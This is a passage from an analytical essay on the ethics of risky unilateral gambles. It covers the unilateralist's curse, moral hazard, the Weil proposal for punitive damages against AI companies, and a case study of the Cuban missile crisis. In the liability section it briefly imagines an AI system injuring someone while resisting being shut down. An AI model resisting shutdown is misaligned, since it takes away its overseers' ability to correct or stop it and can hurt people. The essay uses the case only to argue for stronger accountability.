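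The 2013 draft adds that past unilateralists may simply have been lucky. Luck rarely lasts for centuries, but Bostrom and colleagues answer that the many separate bets may have amounted to a single bet that science and innovation would be beneficial, placed by many people at different times. If so, a long list of successes is roughly as informative as one success. This is possible, but Galileo's astronomy and Ellsberg's leak had little in common that could have made both succeed or both fail. The reply would also make the principle very hard to test, because its defenders could dismiss almost any run of successes as one lucky bet.

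In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein (2020) argues that the pressures against acting alone are as strong as ever. People still conform to the group, stay loyal to friends and punish dissenters, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. His examples of beneficial unilateralists include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. He thinks that people who oppose an initiative should identify its specific harms rather than appeal to a general rule of deference.

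That is good advice when the harms are easy to identify. But the model does not fit some of Hornbein's examples. Slaveholders had not made a well-meaning, independent estimate of the common good, so their opposition was no evidence that Tubman was wrong. As a commenter on Hornbein's post points out, the same problem arises for Galileo and Ellsberg, whose opponents had different values or had taken part in what Ellsberg's leak exposed. Hornbein also claims that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor in the spread of weapons technology, but the cases of Rotblat and the *Progressive* fit that claim poorly.

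Another of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles in 1983 to be a false alarm. Petrov acted alone to *avoid* a possible catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that the curse also works in reverse: if any one of several people can block an initiative, the most pessimistic will block too many good ones, as can happen with vetoes on the UN Security Council. But people can often try again after a mistaken veto, unlike after a mistaken nuclear launch. Praise for Petrov therefore doesn't justify letting individuals gamble with everyone's survival.

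### When nobody can undo the mistake

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the model but thinks society already manages the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for development, because later tests are meant to catch such dangers. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most will fail. Armstrong thinks the curse is a fair warning to individuals in these cases, but that society shouldn't discourage them because of it.

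He sees the curse as a serious problem where such protections are missing. His examples are small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he considers future artificial intelligence an example of all three. Rare disasters also leave little data, so people have to rely on theoretical models and may reach very different estimates, which makes the curse worse. If the errors in the original calculation were twice as large, the chance that one of five agents would take an initiative worth −1 would rise from 58 to 84 percent.

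Armstrong's distinction helps answer the objection from history. Suppose 100 people take lone initiatives. Ten succeed, each producing 20 units of benefit, and 90 fail, each doing 1 unit of harm because others notice and stop it. The net gain is 110. If nobody could stop the failures and each did 10 units of harm, the net loss would be 700. The historical record is mostly of lone initiatives that other people could correct, so it can't establish that they would be worth taking without this protection, even if the success rate stayed the same. And if a single failure ended humanity, there would be no further initiatives.

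A commenter on Hornbein's post objects that people in every age could claim their own technology was uniquely dangerous. That is a good reason to demand evidence that failure in a particular gamble would be irrecoverable. Anyone who says it would be has to explain what the failure would look like and why nobody could contain it.

The introduction of rabbits to Australia shows how a lack of past harm can be misleading. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin imported some from England for hunting. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as an example of the unilateralist's curse, since many other people could also have introduced wild rabbits.

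But *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that people had already brought rabbits to the mainland more than 90 times, beginning with five on the First Fleet in 1788. In at least 30 percent of these cases, they reportedly released the animals into the wild. Some local populations survived, but none overran the continent, so Austin could have pointed to about 70 years of experience. If every release had carried the same risk, 27 harmless releases (30 percent of 90) would have put a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 10 percent on the risk of the next.

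Austin's release was a different gamble because his shipment of 24 included rabbits of wild ancestry, which were probably better at surviving in the bush. The earlier rabbits were mostly domestic, and many had floppy ears, fancy coats and tame habits. Alves and colleagues compared the genes of 62 rabbits from mainland Australia and found that 57, from places thousands of kilometres apart, belonged to one closely related group, which they traced to Austin's release. The rabbits spread at about 100 kilometres a year, and within 50 years they covered an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal.

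If lone actors often turn out to have been too confident about recoverable initiatives, that is a reason to distrust the confidence of someone proposing an irrecoverable gamble. Their successes are a much weaker reason to trust that confidence, because many of them could have recovered from being wrong.

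## Asking who gained, who was exposed and what the verdict encourages

Thomas Austin wanted rabbits to hunt, but farmers bore most of the loss when the rabbits ruined their land. The incentive to take more risk when others bear much of the loss is called moral hazard. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) traces it to actions that nobody else can see. For example, an insurer cannot watch its customers drive, so customers with full insurance have less reason to be careful.

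A gamble with humanity's future can create moral hazard even though the person who takes it will die with everyone else if it fails, because that person's own death is a tiny part of the loss. Suppose an actor values a prize at 10 and their own survival at 50, and the gamble carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. A 90 percent chance of gaining 10 is worth 9 and a 10 percent chance of losing 50 is worth −5, so the gamble is worth +4 to the actor, who would accept any risk below the revolver's one in six. If the other eight billion people also value their survival at 50 but would each get only 1 from the prize, the gamble is worth −4.1 to each of them, or about −33 billion altogether.

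In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor gives the example of an AI company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The interviewer mentions that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the company's expected profit is $50 billion and the expected loss to eight billion people is $80 billion, but each person at the company bears only $10 of that expected loss. The comparison leaves out what customers gain and what future generations lose, but it shows why "I was risking my own life too" is a weak defence.

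### Why liability fails

The usual remedy for moral hazard is to make people pay for the harm they cause, which works only if they can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and companies that cannot. Someone with $30,000 has no more financial reason to avoid causing $100,000 of harm than to avoid causing $30,000, because they would lose everything either way. They also have little reason to insure themselves, since seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward losses they would never have to bear.

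Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. If the plant has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 billion of harm, a $5 million safety system that removes the risk would prevent $20 million of expected harm. But it would save the company only $1 million in expected payments, so the company would be better off without it.

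After extinction, there would be no claimants, no courts and nobody to pay. Compulsory insurance, one of the remedies Shavell considers, would not help, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction and so could sell the cover for almost nothing. Even for smaller disasters, as Weil understands it, policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Shavell also considers safety rules, which apply before anything goes wrong, and criminal penalties, which can deter people with little money to lose. But a threat to imprison someone for causing extinction could not be carried out either, so people can only penalize gamblers who did not end the world.

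### What praise encourages

Survivors tend to do the reverse and reward the gambler. If the risk in the first example were 25 percent, the actor would refuse, because the gamble would be worth 7.5 − 12.5 = −5 to them. If they expected survivors to give them fame worth another 10, the gamble would be worth 15 − 12.5 = 2.5 and they would accept. The fame raises the highest risk they would take from one in six to two in seven, or about 29 percent.

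Praising a gamble that succeeded also sets a precedent. If people take each success as a reason for another gamble with an independent 5 percent risk of extinction, the chance of surviving them all falls quickly.

| Gambles taken | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 60 | 5% |

If each gamble carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, people have only a 51 percent chance of surviving 13 of them. Survivors could point to a perfect record, but the fourteenth gamble would be as dangerous as the first. Anyone who calls one such gamble acceptable should therefore be ready to say how many more they would accept. Some successes are sound precedents, as the Trinity test was for later bombs of the same size, but that test gave people much less reason to trust the next untested technology.

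### The case for rewarding results

There is nevertheless a serious argument for letting results affect how people treat a decision-maker, because the result is often one of the few clues to how careful they were. In Holmström's model, an employer cannot observe a worker's effort, and the result depends on both effort and luck. The best contract pays more for results that are more likely with high effort and less for those that are more likely with low effort. Under the informativeness principle, which Holmström describes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), an additional signal is valuable "if and only if it carries additional information about what the agent did".

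The principle does not support blaming people for plain bad luck. Holmström writes that farm workers should not be held responsible if a natural disaster destroys a crop. Similarly, if a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes, the homeowner should pay a fixed amount for any burglary and the insurer should pay the rest.

Suppose a careful operator has a 1 percent chance of an accident each year and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. An accident is ten times as probable with the careless operator, but a year without one is only 1.1 times as probable with the careful operator. Holmström's formula adjusts pay according to 1 minus the probability of the result under low effort divided by its probability under high effort, which is −9 for an accident and about +0.09 for a safe year. The amount of money this implies depends on the operator's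 attitude to risk, but the penalty for an accident has to be far larger than the bonus for a safe year. Holmström adds that extremely bad results can be the strongest evidence of low effort, so threatening to punish them can be especially effective.

When the accident is extinction, nobody can impose the penalty, and only the small bonus for a safe year is left. Making that bonus large can encourage the gamble much more than it encourages care. Suppose the actor in the first example could halve the risk from 10 to 5 percent by taking care. That would raise the value of the gamble from 4 to 7, before subtracting whatever the actor gives up to take care, so care is worth 3 to them. If surviving also brings fame worth 10, the gamble is worth 13 without care and 16.5 with it, so care is worth 3.5. The fame adds 0.5 to the actor's reason for being careful and 9 to their reason for gambling carelessly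 rather than not at all.

Rewarding visible success can also draw attention away from safety. Holmström thinks pressure on BP's exploration business to be more aggressive was probably one cause of its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Finding oil is easy to measure, while a slight delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry little risk. One remedy is to pay less for easily measured results, so that people lose less by spending time on safety.

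The informativeness principle supports investigating how careful the decider was, because if a judge can see this exactly from the records, the result adds nothing. Holmström notes that organisations often save money by investigating only when a result is bad enough. For existential gambles, this policy would mean never investigating, because a good result would not prompt an inquiry and the worst result would leave nobody to hold one. Holmström also describes checking cases at random, which would at least bring some of the successes under review.

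### Penalising the risk itself

Criminal law can punish people for creating a danger even when nobody gets hurt. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws, someone commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Acting recklessly means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The code also presumes recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, whether or not they believed it was loaded, so a prosecutor in a revolver case could bring this charge even if nobody died.

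Because this penalty falls on survivors, someone is there to impose it. In the first example, a penalty worth more than about 4.4 to the actor would make the 10 percent gamble unattractive. Deterring an actor who sincerely believed the risk was only 1 percent would take a penalty of about 9.5, nearly the whole prize. Taking away the whole prize would deter even someone who thought the risk was tiny, if they wanted the prize for themselves, but it would not deter a shooter who wanted other people to have the cure.

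The offence has other limits. A court still has to decide whether the risk was justifiable, which depends on the earlier questions about evidence and odds. The offence also requires conscious disregard of the risk, so optimists who never noticed the danger have an easier defence than people who calculated it. Finally, a government whose gamble succeeded is unlikely to prosecute itself.

Civil law could follow the same approach. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory* discusses two people who each negligently shot toward the same person. One hit and the other missed by luck, but under ordinary rules only the one who hit has to pay. The philosopher David McCarthy has proposed a principle that would make people liable for the risks they impose, so the lucky shooter would owe something too.

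### Weil's proposal

Weil would use smaller accidents to make AI companies pay for catastrophic risks. Courts usually award compensatory damages, which cover the harm the claimant suffered. Weil would add punitive damages when the accident could have been much worse. In his words, these would "pull forward" the liability for disasters that would leave nobody able to collect.

In an example Weil gives on AXRP, a system causes only limited harm, but the odds were one in 10,000 that it would kill a million people and one in a million that it would end humanity. Those risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths, or $81 billion in total at $10 million per death. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil's post on the calculation, developers should expect to pay roughly as much in damages as the harm they expect to cause. If the system would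 cause an average of ten accidents that people could sue over, all equally relevant to the larger danger, the punitive damages would come to about $8 billion per accident.

Not all accidents would be equally relevant, so Weil considers how much uninsurable risk the company created and how much preventing the accident would also have reduced that risk. If a system injures someone while resisting an attempt to shut it down, the precautions that would have prevented the injury might also prevent a catastrophe, and the damages should be high. If a robot drops a box on someone because of a loose wheel, little or nothing should be added to the damages.

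Weil wants juries to ask what risk the company should have recognised when it released the system. He warns them not to read too much into the accident, since the company did not know the system would fail that way. Jurors would have to apply this *ex ante* standard after hearing about an accident. The Dutch physicians overestimated risks after hearing bad news, which suggests that jurors would find this hard. Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not consistently biased in one direction, but hindsight bias is consistent in that way.

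The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a more mechanical rule. Damages would increase by a set formula the more items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. This would leave juries less discretion, but Weil finds the formula arbitrary and thinks many of the items would not have yes-or-no answers. He concedes that the quantities in his own formula are very hard to estimate.

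A more basic objection is that a catastrophe might come without smaller accidents first. Weil summarizes the proposal in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and in the discussion below it he accepts that the proposal would work poorly if companies expected few such warnings. If the system in his example had only a one in ten chance of causing an accident that people could sue over, the damages for that accident would have to be about $810 billion, and the company would again be judgment-proof.

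Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil agrees that this could happen, so he gives much weight to whether the same precautions would prevent both small accidents and catastrophes. To restrain companies that don't believe in the danger, he would require them to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious insurer would have to agree to the risk. This depends on the insurer expecting to pay the punitive damages, since it would never have to pay for extinction itself.

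Adopting the proposal would require a large change in American law. Weil explains that courts can award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, that the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to compensatory damages, and that no precedent bases them on harm that did not happen. He would also apply strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he notes that people already face strict liability for blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Courts could extend strict liability to AI on their own, but he thinks the new punitive damages would more likely come from legislation.

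Weil was still presenting the framework as a proposal in February 2026, according to a Harvard College event listing (2026). Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes an alternative in which rival AI companies would jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay, with riskier companies contributing more. That would give competitors a reason to watch each other and would increase the maximum victims could recover, but no one could collect after extinction.

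### Wronging people without harming them

If a gamble hurt nobody, it may be unclear what anyone has to complain about. *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) describes a woman who enters her sleeping housemate's room, points a gun at the housemate and plays a single round of Russian roulette. The chamber is empty and the housemate doesn't wake. On a standard account, an event harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The housemate is no worse off, at least until she finds out, but what happened to her clearly matters morally.

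The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that being put at risk can set back a person's interest in having enough safe options. He compares it to laying a trap, which takes away the option of stepping there even if nobody does. According to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, he measures a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use. On this view, the imaginary bomb test of 1942 would have put people at risk even though the air could not have burned.

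Bowen raises several objections. The housemate was asleep, so it is hard to say which option she lost. Babies and people with advanced dementia may be unable to make autonomous choices, but playing roulette with them would be no less serious. Oberdiek's account also depends on the disputed view that an autonomous choice requires a good range of options. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, similarly found his explanation of how risk reduces autonomy inadequate. Oberdiek's account may fit a danger that people have to plan around for years better than it fits a single pull of a trigger.

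Bowen concludes that risk matters morally for some reason other than being harmful. If so, people whom the gamble made better off could still have a complaint. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary and puts it back may do no harm, but still does something the friend had a right to forbid. Survivors can make the same complaint against a shooter who made their lives depend on a spin of the cylinder, even if the cure later saves them.

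A right against all risk would forbid ordinary activities such as driving, which always puts strangers in some danger. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways for defenders of the right to respond. The first counts a risk as a violation only above some threshold. But a threshold high enough to allow driving would probably also allow a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, unless it also depended on how many people would die together. The second lets people infringe the right if they compensate those affected, which nobody could do after extinction.

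*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* suggests a stricter test, that it is wrong to impose risks of harm that people could not realistically repair. This captures what is special about existential gambles, but taken alone it is too strict. It cannot require people to refuse every such gamble, because refusing sometimes leaves a larger risk of extinction in place, as in the earlier choice between 2 and 1 percent.

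### Consent, fair shares and votes

Consent is the clearest way to make a serious risk permissible, as in surgery. Asking everyone on Earth would be impractical, and unanimous agreement would be almost impossible. If each of eight billion people had a 99.9999 percent chance of agreeing, about 8,000 would refuse. Young children could not give informed consent, and a secret project cannot ask anyone outside it. Requiring unanimity would also give each person a veto, even over a gamble that reduced the total danger.

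If people did not consent, a defender might still argue that the gamble was a good bet for each of them. In the first example, everyone else would need a share of the prize worth at least about 5.6 to make up for a 10 percent risk of losing something worth 50. Equal shares are not enough if people have different amounts to lose. Suppose the revolver's cure would give a dying patient 30 more years instead of one. With a one in six chance of death, firing raises the patient's expected remaining life from 1 year to 25. For a healthy child with 70 years ahead, who would gain two more on average from the cure, firing lowers it from 70 years to 60.

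Contractualists, who hold that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about when to make this comparison. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) contrasts an *ex ante* approach, which looks at each person's prospects beforehand, with an *ex post* approach, which looks at how people end up. The *ex post* approach seems to forbid many useful activities, because somebody usually ends up badly hurt. The *ex ante* approach would allow an existential gamble if it improved everyone's prospects, but the child in the example could object under either approach. Even a gamble that passed the *ex ante* test would raise a problem of authority, like the one raised by Williams's trustee and the children's money.

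Democratic authority can answer part of that objection. Governments legitimately impose some risks on citizens who voted against them, for example by building roads. But a national vote gives no say to people in other countries, who would die too. People who lose a vote can also usually try again to persuade the majority, which would be impossible after an extinction. A vote therefore seems weakest as a defence when people could have declined the gamble and remained safe. It is stronger when every option carries a serious risk, because somebody has to choose one. Even then, whoever decides should publish the evidence and consult the other countries if there is time.

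Future people cannot consent or vote. If the gamble ends in extinction, they never exist, so on Bowen's standard account of harm it has not made any of them worse off. Their absence may still be an enormous loss, as it is in Kent's calculation, but none of them would exist to have a complaint. In other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, people would be born with good reason to complain. Telling them that they would never have been born without the dictatorship might not answer their complaint.

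Giving future people a veto over every risk would not work either. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) point out that everyday actions have large and unforeseeable effects on the distant future. They argue that ordinary prohibitions on doing harm, if applied to all these effects, would absurdly require people to do as little as possible. They think the most promising response is to accept a demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the long term. Someone acting for future people would then weigh their interests as a trustee would. The trustee could not decide whether to gamble by imagining future people's gratitude, because only those born after a successful gamble would exist to feel it.

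## The steps applied to one case: the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and spent six days discussing them in secret with a group of advisers known as the ExComm. On 22 October, he revealed the discovery on television, demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and announced a naval blockade to stop further military shipments. He called it a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war. On 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

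A nuclear war in 1962 might not have been an existential catastrophe, since many people might have survived and rebuilt. But Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, estimates that the first exchange could have involved about 3,250 weapons, with a combined explosive power at least 50,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. He thinks it would have endangered much, if not all, of humankind.

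### The options and the evidence

Kennedy and his advisers had five main options.

| Option | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Air strike | Might destroy the missiles quickly | Soviet retaliation, perhaps in Berlin or Turkey |
| Invasion | Could remove any missiles the bombing missed | A land war with Soviet troops |
| Blockade | Applied pressure but left time to negotiate | A clash at sea, with the missiles still in Cuba |
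| Private diplomacy | Let Khrushchev back down without a public confrontation | He might stall while crews finished the sites |
| Acceptance | Avoided an immediate confrontation | Might encourage bolder Soviet moves later |

Most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted military action. In an interview excerpted in Alpha History's *Robert McNamara reflects on the Cuban missile crisis (2003)*, the former defence secretary recalls that 1,080 flights were planned for the first day of the attack and 180,000 troops were mobilised. But Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged Kennedy to explore a peaceful solution first and to make clear that missile bases anywhere were negotiable. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, also recommended trying diplomacy first, because Kennedy could still turn to other measures if it failed.

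The ExComm never seriously considered accepting the missiles, even though McNamara thought they did not change the strategic balance at all. Kennedy objected that he had publicly warned the Soviet Union the month before. If he now did nothing, he told the ExComm, "then I think our risks increase". Bundy, his national security adviser, later argued that acceptance had not been a real option, because the warnings were too clear and Congress was too determined. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found this convincing.

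The advisers had poor information. According to Sherwin's *One Step from Nuclear War* (2012), the CIA estimated that there were 10,000 to 12,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000, and did not know that they had 35 short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Harvard Gazette (2007) puts the number of these tactical missiles at nine and reports that, according to participants at later reunions, Soviet field commanders had authority to fire them without further orders from the Kremlin. The Americans also did not know that each of the four Soviet submarines near the blockade line carried a nuclear torpedo, and they never confirmed whether warheads for the larger missiles had arrived.

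The tactical weapons make Kennedy's refusal to invade look even wiser than it did in 1962, but he deserves no credit for avoiding a danger he didn't know about. He did know that the CIA had only just discovered the larger missiles, so he had good reason to suspect that it had missed other things, and that was a reason to prefer a step he could reverse.

### The participants' odds

The most famous estimate of the risk is Kennedy's. Theodore Sorensen, his adviser and speechwriter, reported in a 1965 biography that Kennedy had thought the odds of the Soviets going to war were "between one out of three and even". Welch and Blight (1987) point out in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Kennedy said this after the crisis. Like Pearl Buck's three in a million, the figure has changed in the retelling. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) presents it as the odds of *nuclear*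 war, and the Harvard Gazette attributes it to historians.

Hellman (2022) reports much lower estimates from other participants. Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at "one in 100", and the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, said they hadn't thought there was any real risk. But McNamara remembered wondering whether he would ever see another Saturday.

Kennedy's figure covers any war and Bundy's only a nuclear one, so both could be right if a war had about a 3 percent chance of becoming nuclear. That chance seems very low for a war over nuclear missiles, so the two men probably did disagree. Hindsight bias could have lowered Bundy's estimate, and Kennedy had a reason to overestimate the risk afterwards, since a high figure made his success more impressive.

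Welch and Blight studied a transcript of the ExComm's meetings on 27 October, the tensest day, and concluded that the chance of the Americans starting a war was close to zero. Kennedy kept returning to the idea of trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, later revealed that Kennedy had secretly arranged for the UN secretary-general to propose the trade publicly if necessary. That left a Soviet attack or an accident as the most likely ways for a war to start.

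The transcript contains only one discussion of how fighting might escalate into a major war. Welch and Blight infer that Kennedy and his closest advisers were confident they could avoid one. Bernstein criticises the ExComm for assuming that nobody would make a catastrophic mistake. Both may be right, since Kennedy and his advisers could have been confident about a danger they had hardly examined.

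### The blockade against its alternatives

Kennedy told his press secretary that a mistake could kill 200 million people. On that figure, a 1 percent risk of nuclear war means 2 million expected deaths. If the risk of war was one in three, and a war had a one in three chance of becoming nuclear, the risk of nuclear war was about 11 percent and the expected deaths were about 22 million. No diplomatic gain could justify such a loss, so the blockade was defensible only if the alternatives were at least as dangerous.

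An attack on Cuba would almost certainly have been riskier than the blockade, even without the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons on the island. It would have killed Soviet soldiers and given Khrushchev very little time to decide how to respond. The blockade let him turn his ships around while he considered his position, and Kennedy could still have attacked later.

Comparing the blockade with acceptance is harder, because the main danger of acceptance lay in the future. Acceptance was more dangerous only if leaving the missiles in place would have raised the later risk of nuclear war by more than the risk the blockade carried. That means a rise of more than one percentage point if the blockade's risk was 1 percent, and more than 11 points if it was 11 percent. Kennedy's defenders therefore make his choice harder to justify when they use his alarming odds to show how brave he was.

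Bohlen's proposal to try a private approach first is the most serious alternative to the blockade. Suppose the blockade carried a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, a private approach carried 1 percent, and a blockade after a failed approach carried 6 percent because the missiles would be closer to completion. Trying the private approach first would then have reduced the total risk if that approach had more than about a one in three chance of succeeding.

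There were reasons to doubt that an early approach to the Soviets would succeed. Soviet officials had repeatedly lied about the missiles, and on 19 October the CIA reported that two of the sites were already operational. An approach would also have revealed that the Americans had found the missiles. But the crisis ended with a private deal much like the one Stevenson had recommended. On 26 October, Kennedy doubted that the blockade alone would be enough, and said that he would get the missiles out only by invading or trading.

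We can't know whether Khrushchev would have accepted the same deal without the pressure of the blockade. But the ExComm should have examined Bohlen's proposal much more carefully, because if a private approach had failed, Kennedy could still have imposed the blockade. On the evidence he had, the blockade was much better than an attack, but probably not the safest option.

### The near misses

Several incidents during the crisis could have started a war that neither leader wanted. An American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to help it. The US military test-fired a long-range missile from California without considering how it might look to the Soviets. General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, broadcast a high alert without encoding it, apparently to intimidate the Soviets. McNamara learned of this only in 1987.

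On 27 October, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot. The ExComm assumed that Moscow had given the order, but Sherwin writes that the local commander had acted without authorisation. The military chiefs urged Kennedy to bomb the missile site, but he refused.

The most famous near miss happened the same day on the Soviet submarine B-59. American ships and aircraft were using small practice explosives to signal the submarine to surface, but its crew had lost contact with Moscow and could not be sure that war hadn't begun. The submarine was unbearably hot, and its carbon dioxide level was dangerous. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), Savitsky then controlled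 his anger. He decided to surface after consulting two officers, one of them Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff.

In an account summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, placed the critical moment *after* B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft were firing near the submarine and shining searchlights on it, and Savitsky thought the war had started. He called for an emergency dive and for the torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down. On this account, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

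In his only known public statement, a talk in 1997, Arkhipov confirmed the frightening encounter on the surface but did not mention his own role or any order to use the torpedo. He presented the danger as hypothetical, saying that the captain could have dived and concluded that he was at war. Arkhipov wanted to protect the navy's reputation, so his silence is weak evidence that Savitsky gave no such order. But Ketov was not on board, and neither Orlov nor the other crew members who supported the story witnessed the exchange on the conning tower.

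Sherwin writes that Savitsky came within seconds of firing, but The National Interest's *Exposed* notes that the warhead needed some preparation and that some people regard Savitsky's order as a momentary loss of temper. The evidence also conflicts on whether a captain could have fired without permission. Sherwin says the captains had that authority, but the security officer on a third submarine reportedly warned its captain that he could not arm the torpedo without approval from headquarters. The evidence indicates a dangerous moment on B-59, but it is too uncertain to estimate precisely how close that moment came to starting a war.

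Even so, near misses provide evidence about the risk beyond the fact of survival. Suppose there were five independent incidents like these. For Bundy's 1 percent to be right, each could have had only about a one in 500 chance of leading to nuclear war, on average. If each had a one in 20 chance, their combined risk was about 23 percent.

The incidents can also outweigh the reassurance from surviving. If the risk of nuclear war was 1 percent, survival was about 1.5 times as likely as it would have been if the risk was one in three. If an incident as serious as the one on B-59 was three times as likely in a crisis with the higher risk, the two pieces of evidence together favour the higher risk by about 2 to 1. The factor of three is only an assumption, and someone who thinks the torpedo was never close to being used could reasonably choose a lower one.

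Kennedy could not have known about these incidents on 22 October, but he could have expected some to happen, because sending nearly 200 ships to confront another nuclear power creates many opportunities for mistakes. He considered part of the danger when he discussed with his advisers how the navy would signal submarines. If Ketov's account is right, this precaution partly worked, because Arkhipov recognised the American signals, though only after the captain had misunderstood the situation.

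### Luck, restraint and overconfidence

In 1969 Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised President Kennedy during the crisis, reviewed Robert Kennedy's memoir of it under the subtitle "Homage to Plain Dumb Luck". Acheson had recommended an immediate surprise attack and stopped attending meetings after others challenged his advice. Attributing the peaceful outcome to luck let him avoid admitting that he might have been wrong. He wrote the review decades before the B-59 incident became public, so he can't have had it in mind.

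McNamara had less reason to say the same thing, since he had helped to manage the crisis and had long denied that luck mattered. After he retired, he said that Kennedy and Khrushchev had been "lucky as well as wise". Bernstein reports that learning about the near misses convinced McNamara that governments cannot manage such crises and must avoid them.

Historians have moved in the same direction. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) describes how early accounts by Kennedy's associates presented the crisis as a triumph of skilful management, while later ones described miscalculation, late compromise and good luck. But even Sherwin, who stresses luck, thinks restraint was essential. Khrushchev did not want a war, and Kennedy insisted on giving him an acceptable way out.

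Williams's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic luck helps reconcile these views. Kennedy counted on Khrushchev to prefer a settlement to war if given time and a way to retreat. He was right, so in this respect the plan succeeded for the reason he expected. But he was not counting on Arkhipov being aboard B-59 rather than one of the other three submarines. The leaders sought a settlement out of restraint, but luck may help explain why they still had time to reach one.

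In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that people have failed to learn from nuclear crises and have become overconfident about controlling them. If a crisis ended well partly because of something nobody controlled, but people credit only good management, they will expect good management to be enough next time. They may then accept a confrontation they would otherwise have avoided. He finds that some sources of this overconfidence are especially acute in France.

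McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, gives a psychological reason to take this seriously. Weather forecasters learn how accurate they are because they make frequent predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Leaders face very few nuclear crises, so they have little chance to correct their overconfidence. As a possible historical example, Bernstein notes that Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, didn't know about the secret missile trade, and wonders whether Johnson would have been more flexible in Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy compromised.

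Several findings would count against Pelopidas's argument. Soviet records might show that nobody on B-59 could have armed the torpedo without permission from headquarters. The outcome that looks like luck would then have been the result of a safeguard. Researchers might also find that leaders who attribute past survival to skill are no more willing to take nuclear risks than those who attribute it to luck. That would undermine the claim about overconfidence even if luck was important in 1962.

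His argument would also be weaker if fear reliably made leaders more careful as the danger grew. Kennedy and Khrushchev did become more cautious, but Fidel Castro, who expected an American attack, wrote to Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Castro's letter supports Pelopidas's doubt that nuclear weapons automatically make leaders cautious.

Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, criticises scholars who try to turn nuclear luck into a probability, because he thinks luck is what nobody can calculate. Nobody can calculate it accurately, but a president choosing between a blockade and a private message still needs to judge which is more likely to go wrong, and a rough range of probabilities helps more with that than a general warning about luck. Anyone who claims that luck prevented a war should be able to say what the lucky event was and what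 would probably have happened without it, because otherwise they could make the same claim about any peaceful year.

### Who could start a war and who was exposed

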